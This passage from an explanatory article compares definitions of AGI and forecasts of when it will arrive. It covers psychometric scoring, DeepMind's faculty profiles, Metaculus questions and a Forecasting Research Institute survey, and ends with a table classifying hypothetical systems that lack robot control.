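$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

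where $s_i$ is the share of the available marks that a model gets for ability $i$. If $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values penalise uneven profiles. At $p = 0.5$, GPT-5 falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. As $p$ approaches 0, both fall to 0, because neither can store long-term memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another ambiguity in the psychometric definition, which leaves out autonomous agency but doesn't settle whether a system that performs well only when someone prompts it should count as AGI.

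*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, includes more of the action view. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. One of them, "generation", covers producing text and speech, but also motor control and controlling a computer. The paper separates the ability to carry out an action from the ability to decide which action to attempt, and it measures speed across the other abilities instead of making it a faculty.

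They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reporting the results as a profile instead of a total. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. The profile prevents excellent mathematics from hiding a poor memory, but a strength can still hide a weakness within the same faculty. For example, if writing and robot control both go into one score for generation, excellent writing could hide an inability to control a robot.

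The two psychological approaches also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that can hide a weak memory, and they say much the same about long prompts used in place of lasting memories. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. They acknowledge that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator, and that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can go online.

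### Forecast questions and their dates

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks separately about "weakly general" AI and the first general AI. An older version of the first question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tasks for a single system:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversation programs;
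- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

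The first three tasks mostly test what a system can already do with language and mathematics. The game tests learning, and its 100-hour cap restricts the system's experience rather than its thinking time, much as Chollet's definition would. The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or report its progress in the game, so its developers can't just join four specialised programs together.

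The second question is harder. A copy of it on another forecasting site, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and both sides can send images and audio. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.

The forecasts have moved a good deal. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus community median for weakly general AI was June 2028. A copy of the question list labelled 26 July has medians of August 2028 for that question and October 2032 for the first general AI. Another copy with the same label has earlier medians, 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. It isn't clear which copy is newer, but the medians for the two questions are about four years apart in the first copy and three in the second.

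Robotics is only one of the differences between the two questions that could explain this gap. The second question also has a harder Turing test, and the older version of the first includes a video game and an exam that limits the training data. Someone who thinks robots will assemble model cars next year could still give a much later date for the second question because of the two-hour conversation. To isolate the effect of robotics, Metaculus would have to ask the same people the second question again with only the robot task removed.

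Leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI doesn't always lead to earlier forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes AGI as a system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050, about two decades later than the forecast on the Metaculus question that requires a robot. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

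Both dates assume that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of agreement by 2050, so without the assumption the median date would be after 2050.

Leaving out physical action therefore doesn't by itself produce an early forecast. The institute's standard is very demanding in another way, because a system that beats top lawyers, accountants and programmers but not top film editors would fail it. The forecasters were also different people, so some of the difference in dates may be due to who answered rather than the definition.

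### A system that passes every written test

Two hypothetical systems pass every written test, but neither can control a robot. One can only read and write, while the other can also handle images and sound and use a computer, all as well as any person.

| Definition or question | Text only | With images, sound and a computer |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | general, if the tests cover learning new skills | general, on the same condition |
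| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.4 at most | up to G.5 |
| Dhar and colleagues | depends on the mix of tasks | depends on the mix of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 72% at most | up to 100% |
| *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | about 38% at most | about 50% |
| Burnell and colleagues | below the human median in perception | depends on the weight of motor control |
| *Physical AI* | not a physical AGI | not a physical AGI |
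| Metaculus, weakly general AI | no | yes, if it learns the game in time |
| Metaculus, first general AI | no | no |
| Forecasting Research Institute | no, since some desk jobs require sight | yes, if its work is as good as its exam results |

The 72% is 100% minus 10% for vision, 10% for hearing and the 8% for working memory that involves images, sound or both. The 38% is based on the assumption that a text-only system scores zero on visual reasoning, one of the four kinds of reasoning in that score.

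Whether the system has a robot changes fewer of the classifications than whether it can handle images and sound, although the dispute about whether language models are general is usually about bodies. The robot decides the answer for Physical AGI and for Metaculus' second question, and without one the system loses half its marks in the LAPITHS score.

The last row shows why passing every written test may not be enough, even for purely mental work. A system can answer every question in an accountancy exam and still fail to notice during a real audit that a client has sent the wrong file. Earlier experiments on the gap between knowing and doing found similar failures.

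"Can't control a robot" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has connected the system to a robot, or that the system has one and drops everything. In the first case, the system might pass the robot task in Metaculus' second question as soon as somebody connected it, while in the second it fails. The learning view would also require testing how much practice the system needed before it stopped dropping things.

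Two forecasters could agree on all of this and still give different dates for general AI. Suppose both expect the second version of the system in 2028 and a robot that can assemble the model car in 2035. One of them, using the definition in *Levels of AGI*, could say that general AI will arrive in 2028. The other, answering Metaculus' second question, would have to say 2035 at the earliest.
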